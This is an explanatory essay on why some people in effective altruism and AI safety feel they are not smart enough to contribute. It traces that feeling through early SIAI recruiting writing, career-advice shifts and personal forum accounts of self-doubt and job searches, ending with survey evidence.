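# Feeling not smart enough for effective altruism and AI safety

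## What is this barrier, and where did it come from?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Their causes include global health, farm animal welfare and the prevention of large catastrophes. AI safety is the research, engineering, policy and supporting work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Its technical core is alignment research, which tries to build AI systems that reliably do what people intend. The two communities overlap. EA donors have paid for a good share of AI safety work, and many people in the field first heard of it through an EA student group or website. AI safety also has origins outside EA, in a small group of people who discussed it on mailing lists and blogs from about 2000.

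Both communities distinguish donating from direct work, which means working on a problem oneself. Within direct work, original research tends to carry the most prestige. People in AI safety most admire researchers who find new approaches to the alignment problem. People in effective altruism often most admire the philosophers and economists who work out which problems matter most, or the grantmakers who fund work on those problems. There are few such jobs, and the people in them often have impressive academic records. Managers, event organisers, web developers and accountants keep the same organisations running, but newcomers read much less about their work.

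Some people who want to help compare themselves with those researchers and conclude that they are not intelligent enough. They then leave, never apply, or take work that suits them badly. Most of the evidence about them is first-person writing on forums, chiefly LessWrong (a discussion site about reasoning and AI) and the Effective Altruism Forum. People who gave up early and completely seldom post there, so the posts over-represent those who stayed or came back.

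### What "not smart enough" can mean

Sometimes the phrase expresses a correct judgement about one role. Someone who has struggled with proofs through two years of university mathematics, despite good teaching and real effort, is probably right not to aim for a job proving new theorems about learning algorithms. Their trouble with proofs doesn't show whether they would do well at running experiments, drafting legislation or managing a laboratory, though it is easy to extend the judgement to every role.

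Another person has the ability, and a record that would convince an outsider, but still believes that they are less able than others think and that they will eventually be found out. Psychologists call this lasting belief the impostor phenomenon, or impostor syndrome.

A general sense of inferiority can also set in when someone joins an unusually selected group. For example, the best mathematician in a secondary school may move to a place where nearly everyone was the best at theirs. Their ability hasn't changed, but their reference group, the people they compare themselves with, has. They may be right about their rank in the new group but wrong to infer that they have nothing to offer.

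These states feel much alike, and one person can be in two of them at once, but they call for different responses. A person who has correctly ruled out theorem-proving needs a different role, while a capable person who feels like a fraud needs outside evidence about their work. Reassurance that would help the second person could lead the first to spend several years on work that doesn't suit them.

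Personal fit is how well a particular person is likely to do in a particular role, compared with others who might fill it. It depends on the role and the competition, so "am I good enough?" has no single answer for anyone. Self-selection here means ruling oneself out before anyone else has assessed one's work. This is often sensible, and it saves both sides time when the judgement is right. But people who rule themselves out usually have less information than anyone else involved, because they have not seen the other applicants and may misunderstand what the job consists of. Their mistakes are also hard to count, because organisations have records of the applicants they turn down but nobody records who read the advertisement and decided not to apply.

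### A page for seed AI programmers

In AI safety, an early and long-remembered source of the impression is the web page "So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, published it in about 2002. He had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000.

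The page is hard to understand without knowing that the institute hoped to write a seed AI itself. LessWrong's *Seed AI* entry defines a seed AI as a general AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human intervention. It might begin with very modest intelligence and end far above the human level, so success would depend on the right starting conditions. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) had set out the design features that would make such a system benevolent, or "Friendly".

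In this view, a few programmers would set the starting conditions for everything that followed, and they could not count on a second attempt. Yudkowsky had already described what this meant for staffing in a July 2001 mailing-list reply, *Re: question for the singularity institute people*. He wrote that some parts of the work might be separable enough to give to a loosely associated programmer, perhaps a part-time volunteer, but the rest would demand "continuous creativity and deep understanding from everyone on the team".

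"So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer" turned that division into something like a job description. One later reader remembered several pages explaining that the very best programmers on the planet might not be good enough. Yudkowsky was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful", though he allowed that having one need not disqualify a person for ever. People who fell short could be donors, and there were a limited number of places for programmers who were not geniuses. In a passage that Jeff Kaufman reproduced in *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017), these programmers would work on tasks that "can be easily modularized away from deep AI issues" and that "any decent True Hacker" could understand.

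A high bar makes sense for one team if a subtle error in the first version of a program would carry over into everything the program later became, because a merely competent colleague would then be a danger as well as a help. This argument does not apply to editors, fundraisers or conference organisers, whose errors other people can correct. Yudkowsky's bar, "better than the best programmers alive", was also a guess based on how hard he expected the problem to be. In 2002 nobody had built anything resembling a seed AI, so nobody had evidence about what sort of person could build one.

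The page put off experts too. Kaufman, a programmer active in effective altruism, asked machine-learning researchers what they knew about efforts to reduce the risks from superintelligent AI. One had a very low opinion of Yudkowsky, which extended to effective altruism as a whole, and cited the seed AI page as the obvious work of a crank. Kaufman admitted that he had at first thought it was a parody. The page was about fifteen years old by then and was still shaping how people saw the field.

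### Ranking people by level

Yudkowsky returned to raw ability more personally in *The Level Above Mine* (2008). The essay starts with a friend's remark that E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who wrote a celebrated book on probability theory, came across as a thousand-year-old vampire, an immensely powerful being in fantasy fiction. Yudkowsky asked whether he gave the same impression, and the friend said no.

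Yudkowsky asked Marcello Herreshoff, who had known him for some time, whether anyone seemed substantially more intelligent by nature than he was, and Herreshoff named the mathematician John Conway. Yudkowsky considered three possible explanations. Perhaps he had not yet mastered a subject as thoroughly as Conway had mastered several. Perhaps their minds had different specialities, and Conway would do less well at AI. Or perhaps Conway was better in every respect, in which case a young Conway who learned the basics could overtake him and quickly solve problems that had weighed on Yudkowsky for years.

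Yudkowsky also suggests in the essay, as a rule of thumb, that people cannot tell apart levels of ability too far above their own. His example was a well-meaning stranger who once told him that he was really bright and ought to go to college. He wrote that perhaps anything more than about one standard deviation up begins to blur, though he called the figure a wild guess. If the rule is even roughly right, newcomers have reason to doubt their own verdicts, because a beginner who finds every researcher dazzling has learned little about how far above them any particular one is.

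A discouraged reader would more likely remember the ending. Yudkowsky declined to offer the usual consolation that people who fall short of Jaynes or Conway can still do important things in their field, "Because I do know… that's not how it works." Readers of the original blog post pressed him on this. One pointed out that the mathematician Richard Hamming, in a famous talk on how to do great research, had taken more or less the view Yudkowsky was rejecting. Yudkowsky replied that a poker player who can afford the ante at the high-stakes table is free to talk about how little the ante matters. Robin Hanson, the economist who shared the blog, thought the premise was mistaken because this sort of mathematical talent was not closely tied to accomplishment outside mathematics.

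Yudkowsky applied all of this to himself, and he kept working. He even gave the possibility of being outclassed as a reason to write, so that a younger reader might start from his results and go further. Still, readers who already suspected they were several levels down could find words for that suspicion in the essay, but no suggestion of what someone at their level might do.

### The 2009 call for visiting fellows

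In December 2009 the institute tried to undo some of the damage. The previous summer, fifteen LessWrong readers had gathered in a house in Santa Clara, California, to work on projects about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. In *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, Anna Salamon (2009) invited more people to come at any time of year. She wrote that more than one "brilliant, capable person" had not contacted the institute because they doubted they were "good enough", and added, "That kind of timidity destroys the world, by failing to save it." She urged readers who were interested but unsure whether to apply to send an email and "Let us be the one to say 'no'."

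She reasoned that reading one more application takes a few minutes, while missing a capable applicant might lose years of good work. An institute in that position should want to hear from people whose chances are quite low, as long as the chance multiplied by the value of a good fellow outweighs the time spent reading. This calculation leaves out the burden on the applicant, who needs time and nerve to apply and bears the disappointment. Nineteen people had written by the time Salamon gave a count in the comments. One of them mentioned how long it had taken to compose the email and get over "the diffidence you're accurately assuming", and the email then landed in Salamon's spam folder. Another wrote on 10 January and later asked publicly whether the message had arrived.

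The list of wanted qualities differed sharply from the older page's. Salamon asked everyone to have the ability to get things done, a serious aspiration to rationality, and a passion for reducing existential risk. She also listed fourteen optional traits and told readers that they did not need them all. "Dazzling brilliance at math or philosophy" was one. Others included management experience, an interest in other people, legal training, web design, reliability with mundane tasks, and being different from the typical LessWrong reader in a way that might reveal something the rest had missed. The sample projects ranged from decision theory (the formal study of rational choice) to improving the LessWrong wiki and making popular videos. Fellows got room, board and, if they needed it, airfare, but no other stipend, which will have ruled out some people for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

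### What readers had taken from the older page

The comments under the call are the best surviving evidence of how the seed AI page affected readers. One commenter said that the document, or one like it, had "smacked of 'only the cool kids can play with us'", but granted that Yudkowsky must constantly meet people who thought Friendly AI was easy. Another had concluded that the institute could use only donors and programmers. Someone who had applied that same day said the document had discouraged them from thinking they could be useful at all, until people from the institute gave them a different impression. Others said they had once believed the same thing, and one reported that almost everyone they had discussed it with outside the institute had believed it too.

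Some readers filled in a threshold for themselves and set it very high. One commenter said the page always brought to mind Reid Barton, the first person to win four gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but supposed that this was well above the minimum Yudkowsky had meant to convey. In another LessWrong discussion, a reader recalled the message as being that anyone with an IQ "below 9000" should only give the institute money, then explained that the number was their own interpretation and that the page might not have mentioned IQ at all.

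Yudkowsky replied in the 2009 thread that the page described what it took to be a developer on "the Final Programming Team of the End of the World", not to work for SIAI "in any capacity whatsoever". He accepted that the page needed updating and said he had not looked at it in a long while. In another comment, apparently also his, he put part of the difference down to temperament, saying that Salamon and the colleagues around her could cooperate with a much wider range of people than he could.

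Yudkowsky did not lower the bar for the team itself. When another commenter suggested looking for talent at Google, Intel, IBM and DARPA (the American military's research agency), he called this "not nearly high-end enough" and spoke of olympiad winners and young superstars. The misunderstanding was about which jobs the bar applied to. For seven years, the demanding requirements for a handful of jobs had been the most vivid thing many outsiders knew about working at the institute, and the correction appeared in a comment thread.

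Two people in the same thread had felt this doubt and gone anyway. One, a software developer from Sweden, used a holiday to spend five weeks at the house in 2009. Beforehand, the developer worried most about not being "anywhere near talented enough" to take part, but found plenty to do, working on the website for the institute's annual conference, a forecasting project, and papers with two of the researchers. The developer still did not claim to match the others' talent, but thought their own comparative advantage (the work a person gives up least by doing) lay in persistence and programming skill. They most regretted having lurked for so long. The other, an intern that summer who had also doubted their ability to contribute, was back as a volunteer writing academic papers.

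These accounts are good evidence that the page discouraged some people who later proved useful, but we can't tell from them how many. Everyone who spoke up was still reading LessWrong in December 2009, the programme had gone well for the visitors who praised it, and Salamon's "more than one" could mean two people or twenty.

The new welcome still involved ranking people. An eighteen-year-old who had just dropped out of high school, and who rarely understood the mathematics, asked in the thread which skills to develop. Salamon urged them to email her, and also replied in the thread for silent readers. She recommended learning mathematics, physics, programming or possibly analytic philosophy, as well as how to deal with people, keep track of details and finish things. Almost all of that can be taught. But her first item was an "unusual ability to weigh evidence fairly", and she warned that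 someone "as bad a thinker as 95% of the population" could do harm by acting on abstract conclusions. A nervous reader could use the comment as a study plan, or start worrying that they belonged to that 95%.

### Back to the olympiads

The fellows programme was short-lived in that form. It was due to end in March 2011, with a "Rationality Bootcamp" to follow in the summer, according to notes of an interview by GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator. By 2012 the institute was again writing publicly about an elite team. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, proposed in *Reaching young math/compsci talent* (2012) to look for recruits at the mathematics olympiad and on TopCoder, a site for competitive programmers. One commenter was very happy with the approach but uneasy about the word "young", and asked whether the institute would turn away Edward Witten, the eminent mathematical physicist,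 because he was sixty.

*Building toward a Friendly AI team* (2012) describes the later stages of such a search. The institute would pick the most altruistic, trustworthy, hard-working and determined candidates, try them out for three months, and keep the best few. Muehlhauser also told a volunteer that the institute needed "lots of help besides elite young math/compsci talent", and gave them a colleague's address. But this wider invitation was only a reply to a comment, while the plan for the core team was a public post.

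### Effective altruism, universities and direct work

Effective altruism began with a standard that had little to do with intelligence. In 2009, the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in Oxford, which asked its members to pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities, something a nurse could do as fully as a professor. Its sister organisation 80,000 Hours, founded in Oxford in 2011 to give careers advice, first became known for "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate more.

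The emphasis shifted in 2015. In July, MacAskill published *80,000 Hours thinks that only a small proportion of people should earn to give long term* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He said that about 15 per cent of altruistic graduates "from a good university" who were open to any career should aim to earn to give. Later that year Benjamin Todd, the other founder of 80,000 Hours, argued in *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* that many of the most pressing problems were shorter of skilled people than of money. MacAskill's wording shows which readers he had in mind, though neither piece was about who could be an effective altruist. Many people who read this kind of career advice did not go to what he would have called a good university.

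The movement also recruited at highly selective universities. It grew through student groups, with Oxford and Cambridge among the earliest, and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports such groups, later concentrated its paid campus organisers on a short list of "focus universities" that included Oxford, Harvard and Stanford. With few staff, the Centre looked for students who were likely to reach influential positions, and famous universities have many of them in one place. A new member at an EA meeting or conference was likely to find a room full of graduates of a few highly selective universities. This probably affected whom newcomers compared themselves with, though this is inferred, as none of these documents records how readers felt.

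As the advice shifted from giving towards direct work, it also became harder to succeed by the community's standards. Any number of people can pledge and donate, but each research post goes to a single applicant, so more members came to measure themselves against a hiring process that would reject most of them.

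## What happened to people who thought they were not smart enough?

### Drifting away

Olivia Addy had a sociology degree from a mid-ranking university and a job in communications at a housing association. In mid-2022, after nearly a year in effective altruism, she wrote on the EA Forum that she didn't fit in because she was not smart enough. She had never really felt that way before she joined. Her title used the word "dumb", but she explained in the comments that she only meant people of average intelligence.

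To her, EA seemed aimed at people who had taken very hard degrees at Oxford or Harvard and learned to code at eight. She had no lucrative side project, she didn't spend her evenings on AI alignment, and much of what she read on the Forum was too hard for her to understand. She accepted that the movement should want the most intelligent people working on the most pressing problems. But most people have not been to Oxford or Harvard, many have not been to university at all, and even giving away a tenth of a salary is hard for someone with a family and rising bills. She worried that others like her would arrive excited, find no place for themselves, and lose interest.

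Her ability can't have changed much in a year, so the feeling probably came from comparing herself with a new group of people. She seems to have encountered them mainly online. A few months earlier she had gone alone to an EA conference in Oxford, and in *What I learnt from attending EAGx Oxford* (2022) she reported leaving "with a new sense of confidence". She had written down beforehand what would count as a good, a great and a mind-blowing outcome, and decided she had reached "great", which meant feeling inspired, having more direction in her career and making one lasting connection. Her regrets were practical, such as booking too many talks and too few one-to-one meetings. In the later thread she said she had got on well with every EA she had talked to, but struggled with what she saw online.

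Conferences don't reassure everyone. Another Forum member left a 2022 conference convinced that the other people there were brilliant, and felt inadequate beside them. 80,000 Hours had already turned this person down for careers advice, and a grantmaker had rejected them too. They guessed that the jobs 80,000 Hours advertised would suit fewer than 0.001 per cent of people, or about 80,000 worldwide.

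Writing the post seems to have helped Addy. She told commenters that it was good to know she wasn't alone, and that she had probably been too hard on herself for not following the Forum when many others couldn't follow it either. When several people suggested donating, she replied that she already gave away part of her income but wanted her career to make the world better too, and "that is where I was getting stuck". She was considering a blog that would explain EA ideas to a wide audience. Even while she doubted that the movement had room for her, she was about to lead her first session of an introductory course for newcomers that weekend.

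Soon afterwards Addy wrote another post, *Why does no one care about AI?* It was about one of the subjects that had made her feel out of place, and it got dozens of comments. She stayed involved in those weeks, but her comments don't show whether the blog ever appeared or whether she found the kind of work she wanted.

In *Mediocre EAs*, an EA Forum member asked what people who are not brilliant do after they discover effective altruism, and described the drift she feared. Many can't get a one-to-one careers call. They have ordinary jobs, they grow older and start families, and EA "inevitably falls" down their list of priorities. They don't have enough time to write for the Forum, especially as she thought that unpolished posts by unknown users did badly there. People can drift away like this without ever deciding that they are too stupid, because they have nothing in particular to do and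 other parts of life take up their time.

### The belief that only the top 1 per cent count

Some people who stay lose heart because they think nothing they could do would matter. Julia Fabienne Sandkühler (2021) wrote *Can I have impact if I'm average?* after a friend in the movement told her that only the best 0.1 to 1 per cent of people in a field can have an impact. She had found that quite a few others believed this too, and some said it had dragged them down a lot.

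Sandkühler traced it to a mismatch between what people know and what they can feel. People in EA know that saving many lives is far better than saving a few, but nobody can feel the full difference. So they attach their strongest feeling to the most useful career they can imagine, then scale down in proportion for everything else. Suppose a person can feel the importance of at most about a hundred lives, and gives that maximum to a career that saves 10,000. A career that saves ten people is a thousandth as good, so it gets a thousandth of the feeling, which is the right amount for a tenth of one life. The ratio between the two careers is correct, but the person has badly undervalued both. She thought people outside EA tend to make the reverse mistake, feeling the value of one life properly but failing to multiply it.

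Her argument is about how much a modest achievement is worth. It doesn't settle how much of the total good the top 1 per cent do, and she allowed that 80,000 Hours was "probably rightly" concentrating on them. Her friend had started from a claim about who has the largest impact and concluded that everyone else has none, which doesn't follow even if the claim is true. Her argument doesn't change the fact that a person who could save a hundred people but saves ten has done much less than they might have.

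Her best example was a student at a careers workshop she ran for holders of a Studienstiftung scholarship, which Germany awards to outstanding students. He had just realised that he could do far more good by changing career, and said something like "Oh man, what I have been doing was worthless". She answered that he seemed to have noticeably improved people's lives, and that having better options did not change that. He had passed a demanding selection for talent and wasn't complaining of a lack of it. People who don't doubt their intelligence can evidently feel the same discouragement if they compare what they have done with the best thing anyone could do.

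### Ruling oneself out

A data scientist in Finland had a degree in mathematics and a master's in computer science that included machine learning. In 2018 she started building AI systems for a large consulting company and joined a university EA club, where friends told her that AI might threaten humanity. She was unconvinced, which grew awkward as she became more involved, because her skills made her an obvious candidate to work on the problem if it was real.

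In 2022 she described how she had avoided making up her mind about AI risk. At first she said she didn't know enough to have an opinion. Later she told herself she wasn't talented enough to work on it anyway, whether it was important or not. She found plenty of support for this on the 80,000 Hours website, where the career stories featured exceptional people and some of the advice was meant to find ten or twenty people worldwide for a particular field. She estimated that the site was trying to change perhaps 500 careers, and thought hers could hardly be among the 500 most important on Earth. Then a podcast episode persuaded her that the work required a doctorate from a specific group at a specific top university, which left her a bit sad but also relieved. A computer science student in her local group heard the same part of the episode and concluded that a motivated person didn't need a doctorate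 at all.

She gave up the excuse after noticing two things. An advertisement for a machine-learning bootcamp for people interested in AI safety described work much like what she did every day. And the people around her whose views on AI risk were firm enough to plan careers on were not significantly more intelligent or more mathematical than she was. She then read two well-known books on the danger, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, and took an introductory course on AI safety. Afterwards, she still had no settled opinion about how serious the risk was.

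Her story is mainly about doubting an argument, but for a while she described that doubt as a lack of talent. If asked then why she wasn't working on AI safety, she would have said she wasn't good enough. She liked her friends in the group and was afraid of insulting them, and it is easier to tell friends that their cause is beyond your abilities than that it might be mistaken. Some other people who give low ability as their reason may also doubt the argument, perhaps without having noticed.

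Doubt can also lead people to prepare more before they apply. On a call, an 80,000 Hours adviser recommended that another Forum member learn machine learning to do technical safety research. The member hesitated, worried that even after studying it they wouldn't be a good enough software engineer for a research engineering job, and part of them wanted to get better at ordinary software engineering first. This may have been a sensible order to learn things in, or a way to put off applying for another year.

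In *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge*, Wei Dai (2025) describes ruling himself out of AI safety before the field existed. As a first-year computer science student, he read Vernor Vinge's 1992 science fiction novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* and began to worry that AI would eventually take over. He decided he wasn't "smart or conscientious enough" to contribute to the core of the problem, because plenty of much smarter and harder-working people would eventually work on it. He took no AI courses and went into applied cryptography, hoping to reduce the danger indirectly by making computer networks more secure.

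Working in cryptography did little to raise Dai's opinion of his own ability. As an intern, he struggled to learn the general number field sieve, a method for factoring very large numbers. He met another intern who had mastered it in the same three months and was presenting an improvement on the state of the art. Dai still calls himself smart but not world-class. He scored 1440 on the SAT, the American university entrance test, which was the 99th percentile at the time, though he suspects this understates his ability.

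He still did well. In 1995 he released Crypto++, a free library of cryptographic code, and in 1998 he published "b-money", one of the first descriptions of a digital currency based on a public ledger, some years before Bitcoin. He later proposed updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looks best from its original beliefs instead of updating its probabilities on what it observes. He says he was also the first person to argue for pausing AI development because making it safe is technically difficult, in a 2004 mailing-list post.

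As a student, Dai judged his own rank about right, if his present opinion of himself is sound. He was more wrong about other people, because the crowd of better-qualified people he expected did not appear for many years. He was nearly alone in working on several of the questions he thought most important. He now attributes most of his success to good judgement about which problems and approaches were promising. It would have been hard for him to detect that judgement by comparing himself with other interns on a factoring algorithm.

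Dai may have lost nothing by staying away from AI at first. He thinks cryptography taught him to look for flaws in his own ideas, because cryptographers who miss one risk public humiliation. Money from a software product he had developed let him stop paid work in his late twenties and think about whatever he liked. A student who had gone straight into AI might not have gained either the habit or the money. Dai also says he can't rule out luck, and few people could copy his route.

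Dai had written about doing well after underrating himself, but one reader of his essay took little comfort from it. This person had scored at the 80th percentile on the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and guessed that this meant an IQ of "merely 120ish". They had worked in industry with word vectors, which represent the meanings of words as lists of numbers, and had done some simple experiments on language models. Safety organisations had interviewed and rejected them. They had often thought that any money spent on them would do more good if it went to a more talented researcher, and after reading that someone at the 99th percentile had felt inadequate, they wondered whether their own efforts had much point. The rejections are evidence about the reader's prospects in that job market, which Dai, as a student, didn't have. The percentile is weaker evidence, since it ranks them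 only against other people who want to go to law school.

### Losing years to a short list of employers

Denise Melchin's *My mistakes on the path to impact* (2020) is the most detailed of these accounts. Melchin found effective altruism in 2012, a few months before starting a mathematics degree in Germany, and had always meant to become a researcher. As a student she won a couple of scholarships and volunteered a lot for the movement, including work on large grants. She also did two unpaid internships at EA organisations, finishing the second in summer 2017.

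In 2018 she applied for about seven research and grantmaking jobs at EA organisations. She reached the last stage four times but got no job. The closest she came was when Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the movement, offered her a three-month trial as a research analyst, but it turned out that the funder couldn't provide visas. In 2019 she worked part-time for an academic researcher for a few hundred hours, then stopped because she saw no route to a secure post. Late that year she applied for ordinary jobs open to science graduates without experience. She started as a data analyst in the British civil service in January 2020, almost three years after graduating. By November she had been promoted to a role managing staff.

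She had spent more than two of those years unemployed or underemployed while wanting to work, and her misery about it had reduced her "to tears each week". The misery more or less vanished overnight when she started the new job.

At first she was, if anything, too confident in her ability. When she joined, people gave her extremely positive feedback, senior figures invited her to exclusive events, and the leader of one organisation told her that she could work there, which she took literally. From about 2015, as talk spread that EA was short of talent, she began to assume that an EA organisation would employ her after her degree. She had previously been open to academia, advocacy, or earning money to give away. She stopped trying for good grades because they now seemed unnecessary. She had also dropped her political work because she believed people in the movement didn't think much of it.

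Melchin began to doubt her competence later, and the rejections made her doubts worse. She was "endlessly confused" about why she did so well in some settings and still got nowhere, and often wondered whether something was seriously wrong with her. But unlike people who rule themselves out on grounds of ability, she still applied for the few suitable jobs she saw. She wrote that she would have been keen to apply for more, but she was interested only in EA organisations, and they had too few openings.

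She also doubted her judgement, and that doubt did do harm early on. Between about 2015 and 2019, the main message she took from the community was that she shouldn't trust her own judgement and should defer to others, though nobody told her to whom. People in EA were warning at the time that a badly planned new project could cause damage. She reasoned that if her judgement wasn't good enough to start a project, it wasn't good enough to choose a career either, even where a bad choice could do very little harm. So she deferred to a vague sense of what "the community" wanted, which led her to think that only EA organisations counted. She also accepted its encouragement to take risks, which she later realised was meant for well-credentialed graduates without responsibilities. She had dependents and didn't consider herself well-credentialed.

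On this evidence, applying to a narrow list of employers caused most of the harm to Melchin's career. Of the mistakes she describes, she gives the most weight to not building widely useful skills and to making only a handful of applications, all in one small sector. In a comment on the post, her husband estimated that she lost about two years of her career to the focus on EA organisations "for no gain". He is not a neutral witness, but he watched it happen. Her distrust of her own judgement helps explain why the list stayed short for so long. Her doubts about her intelligence explain little of the delay, though they must have made it harder to bear.

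Her record in those applications was also better than it felt. Suppose a candidate who reaches the final stage has a one in three chance of getting the job. Someone who reaches it four times will still get no offer about one time in five ((2/3)⁴ = 16/81). These odds are invented, but at any plausible odds, four near misses are weak evidence of incompetence, and reaching the final stage in more than half of one's applications is fairly good evidence against it. Melchin later concluded that her lack of offers needed no special explanation, because most people who want a job as badly as she did apply for more than one competitive post every month or two.

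She learned more about her abilities from working than from her job search. She had never understood why people put so much emphasis on "figuring out what you are good at", but in the civil service she found that it mostly meant learning how good other people were at the same things. Colleagues praised traits she had thought of as weaknesses, and she was better at them than other analysts. She also came to think that she had been wrong to assume employers were judging whether she was "a generally smart and capable person", and that she would have done better to show how she could help with their specific problems.

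Many readers recognised the story. One Forum member who collected accounts of career frustration counted 161 people who had voted for Melchin's post. An anonymous applicant's account of a year spent applying for EA jobs had 194 voters, and eight commenters described similar disappointment or losing a similar amount of time. People may vote for a post because the same thing happened to them or just because it is well written, so these totals can't be used to estimate how many years people lost. But they suggest that failing to get hired was familiar to people who had done nearly everything the community seemed to ask of them.

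### Carrying on without knowing whether to stop

Some people worry instead that they have believed in themselves for too long. In *I got into AI at the worst time possible*, a LessWrong post from about 2024, Prometheus wrote about wanting to work on AI since 2015. With no technical background, Prometheus took a computer science degree and then a job in cybersecurity, planning to get established and earn some money before switching. In the autumn of 2022 they resigned and accepted a one-year grant to learn alignment research from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports people working on existential risk. ChatGPT came out two months later, and soon, Prometheus wrote, "even my mother was talking about AI".

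The rejection letters that followed usually mentioned 400 to 700 applicants for each job. Prometheus calculated a 0.25 per cent chance at best, far worse than the odds of getting into Harvard. Prometheus did occasional temporary work for an organisation short of money, and sometimes reached the final interview at a large AI laboratory. They could not tell whether persistence was wise or was "dragging me ever-closer to permanent unemployment". If AI kept improving, they might also be unable to return to their old jobs in software and security.

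The 0.25 per cent figure is probably too pessimistic. If the same 500 people apply for twenty different posts, only one in 500 gets each post, but twenty of them end up with jobs, which is 4 per cent. Someone who reaches final interviews at large laboratories should expect to do better than the average applicant in that pool. But this doesn't settle what to do, because a person can come close for years without getting a job, and each near miss is a reason to try again. Melchin kept searching for a similar reason. She found the thought that the whole path might fail "too horrifying to seriously contemplate".

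Prometheus hardly mentions ability, apart from a joking reference to a "not-too-bright, vain part of me" that resents the competition. They blamed timing, and were sure that switching a year sooner would have made everything far easier. They had given up a job in computer security to enter alignment research just as many others had the same idea. Several people replied that securing AI systems against theft was useful, neglected, and close to what Prometheus already knew how to do. Another suggested keeping a normal job for three or four days a week and doing safety work on the other days. Dai, by contrast, gave up on AI safety when almost nobody was working on it, went into computer security, and later returned to the subject with money and time of his own.

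Prometheus may still prove right to have persisted. At the time of the post they had been trying for perhaps two years, no longer than many people spend on a master's degree.

In *Giving Up on Saving the World*, Gordon Seidoh Worley (2026) recalled deciding at nineteen, in the summer of 2001, to devote his life to protecting the world from superintelligent AI, after online conversations with Yudkowsky. "I wasn't up to the task yet", he wrote, but neither was anyone else. He began a doctorate in mathematics and left it, joined a startup that failed, and moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2013, where he worked at another startup and thought about AI on nights and weekends. By 2020 he had realised that philosophy interested him more than AI safety engineering, and he began writing a book on the philosophy he had needed to think clearly about AI. He finished the book in 2026 and gave up on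 saving the world soon afterwards, in November.

Worley never saw his early unreadiness as a personal failing, because he thought the whole field was unready. He still thinks that some of his ideas are good and might even help. Twenty-five years would be a long time to spend in the position Prometheus described, but Worley had a salary for most of them, and for much of that time he had a separate career and did research as what he called a hobby. Being wrong about the research would therefore have hurt him much less than it would have hurt someone in that position.

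### How far to trust the accounts

These accounts, like most forum posts on the subject, come from people who stayed in touch with the community. Even Worley announced on LessWrong that he was giving up.

The writers also differed in how long after the events they wrote. Dai was explaining a decision he had made about three decades earlier, in an essay about the sources of his own success, and hindsight may have made his memory of it neater. Melchin wrote in the first year of a job that she loved. She could barely imagine how she had come to hold some of her earlier beliefs, and warned that her analysis of the causes was probably somewhat misguided. Addy and Prometheus described the feeling while they still had it, so their accounts are better evidence of what it was like, but neither knew how things would turn out. Sandkühler mostly reported what other people had told her.

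None of these people can know what would have happened if they had acted differently. Melchin would very probably have found work sooner if she had applied to forty employers in 2017, because she did find it once she looked more widely. Other guesses are no firmer than that, and nobody can say whether Dai would have achieved more by taking AI courses.

Feeling not smart enough doesn't predict well what people do next. In 80,000 Hours' *My experience with imposter syndrome* (2022), Luisa Rodriguez writes that when MacAskill asked for her help with a book, she felt she had tricked him into thinking she was a good researcher. Someone who ruled themselves out could have described their work the same way.

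People who correctly judged that they were not smart enough are the hardest to find. Someone who tries research, finds that they are not good at it, and settles happily into other work has no grievance or surprising success to write about. Forum accounts will therefore make self-doubt look mistaken more often than it is. One EA Forum member could not tell whether they were an impostor or a bad fit. They asked to hear from anyone who had left a role because they weren't achieving enough and who still believed they had made way for someone more capable.

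## How common is the feeling, and does talk of brilliance add to it?

Nobody seems to have asked a large sample of people in effective altruism or AI safety whether they feel intelligent enough to contribute. Several surveys have covered related subjects, such as self-doubt, career obstacles, and the qualities that make a person effective. They suggest that self-doubt is common in both communities, but they give little idea of how much of it is about intelligence.

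### How often people report self-doubt

The most direct figures come from a small survey of people in Australia and New Zealand. Seventeen of the 37 respondents worked in AI safety and the other 20 hoped to. The organiser first interviewed 35 people for about an hour each, then based the questionnaire on the difficulties they described. Thirty-six respondents answered a question about how often they had felt negative emotions, such as low confidence, self-doubt or fear of failure, while pursuing a career in AI safety. Five said always, 13 often and 12 sometimes, while only one said never.

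The question covers more than doubts about intelligence, since someone can also fear failure because there are hardly any jobs. Respondents rated the lack of well-paid local jobs as their biggest obstacle, at 3.11 on a scale from 0 to 5, followed by a lack of mentors (3.03) and confusion about how much more they needed to learn (2.72). People in technical work were about as likely to report negative emotions at least sometimes (17 of 20) as people in governance (11 of 13). If worries about mathematical talent were the main cause, the technical group should have reported these emotions more often, though the groups are too small to rule out such a difference.

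It's also hard to say whether these figures are unusual. Dena Bravata and colleagues (2020) reviewed 62 studies in *Prevalence, Predictors, and Treatment of Impostor Syndrome*. Estimates of how many people had impostor syndrome ranged from 9 to 82 per cent, depending largely on the questionnaire and cut-off score. Trainee doctors or new lawyers might have answered the Australian question in much the same way.

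Anecdotes from effective altruism are consistent with this. A newcomer at EAGx Virtual, an online EA conference, reported that impostor syndrome and deep uncertainty had dominated their conversations with early- and mid-career people. One person felt bad about not having started a charity by the age of 16. Another was starting one, and compared themselves with founders who had begun ten years earlier and now worked all over the world. The newcomer, a data scientist for a company that digitises clinics in Rwanda, had also begun to wonder whether that job did enough good. In these examples, people doubted their achievements, and nobody mentioned intelligence.

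Some people are probably prone to the feeling before they enter the field. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that alignment researchers scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxiety and other negative emotions. Of the traits on which the researchers scored above average, neuroticism showed the largest difference. A person who worries easily may be drawn to a field about catastrophic risk, and may also worry about whether they are good enough for it.

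### Obstacles, complaints and reasons for leaving

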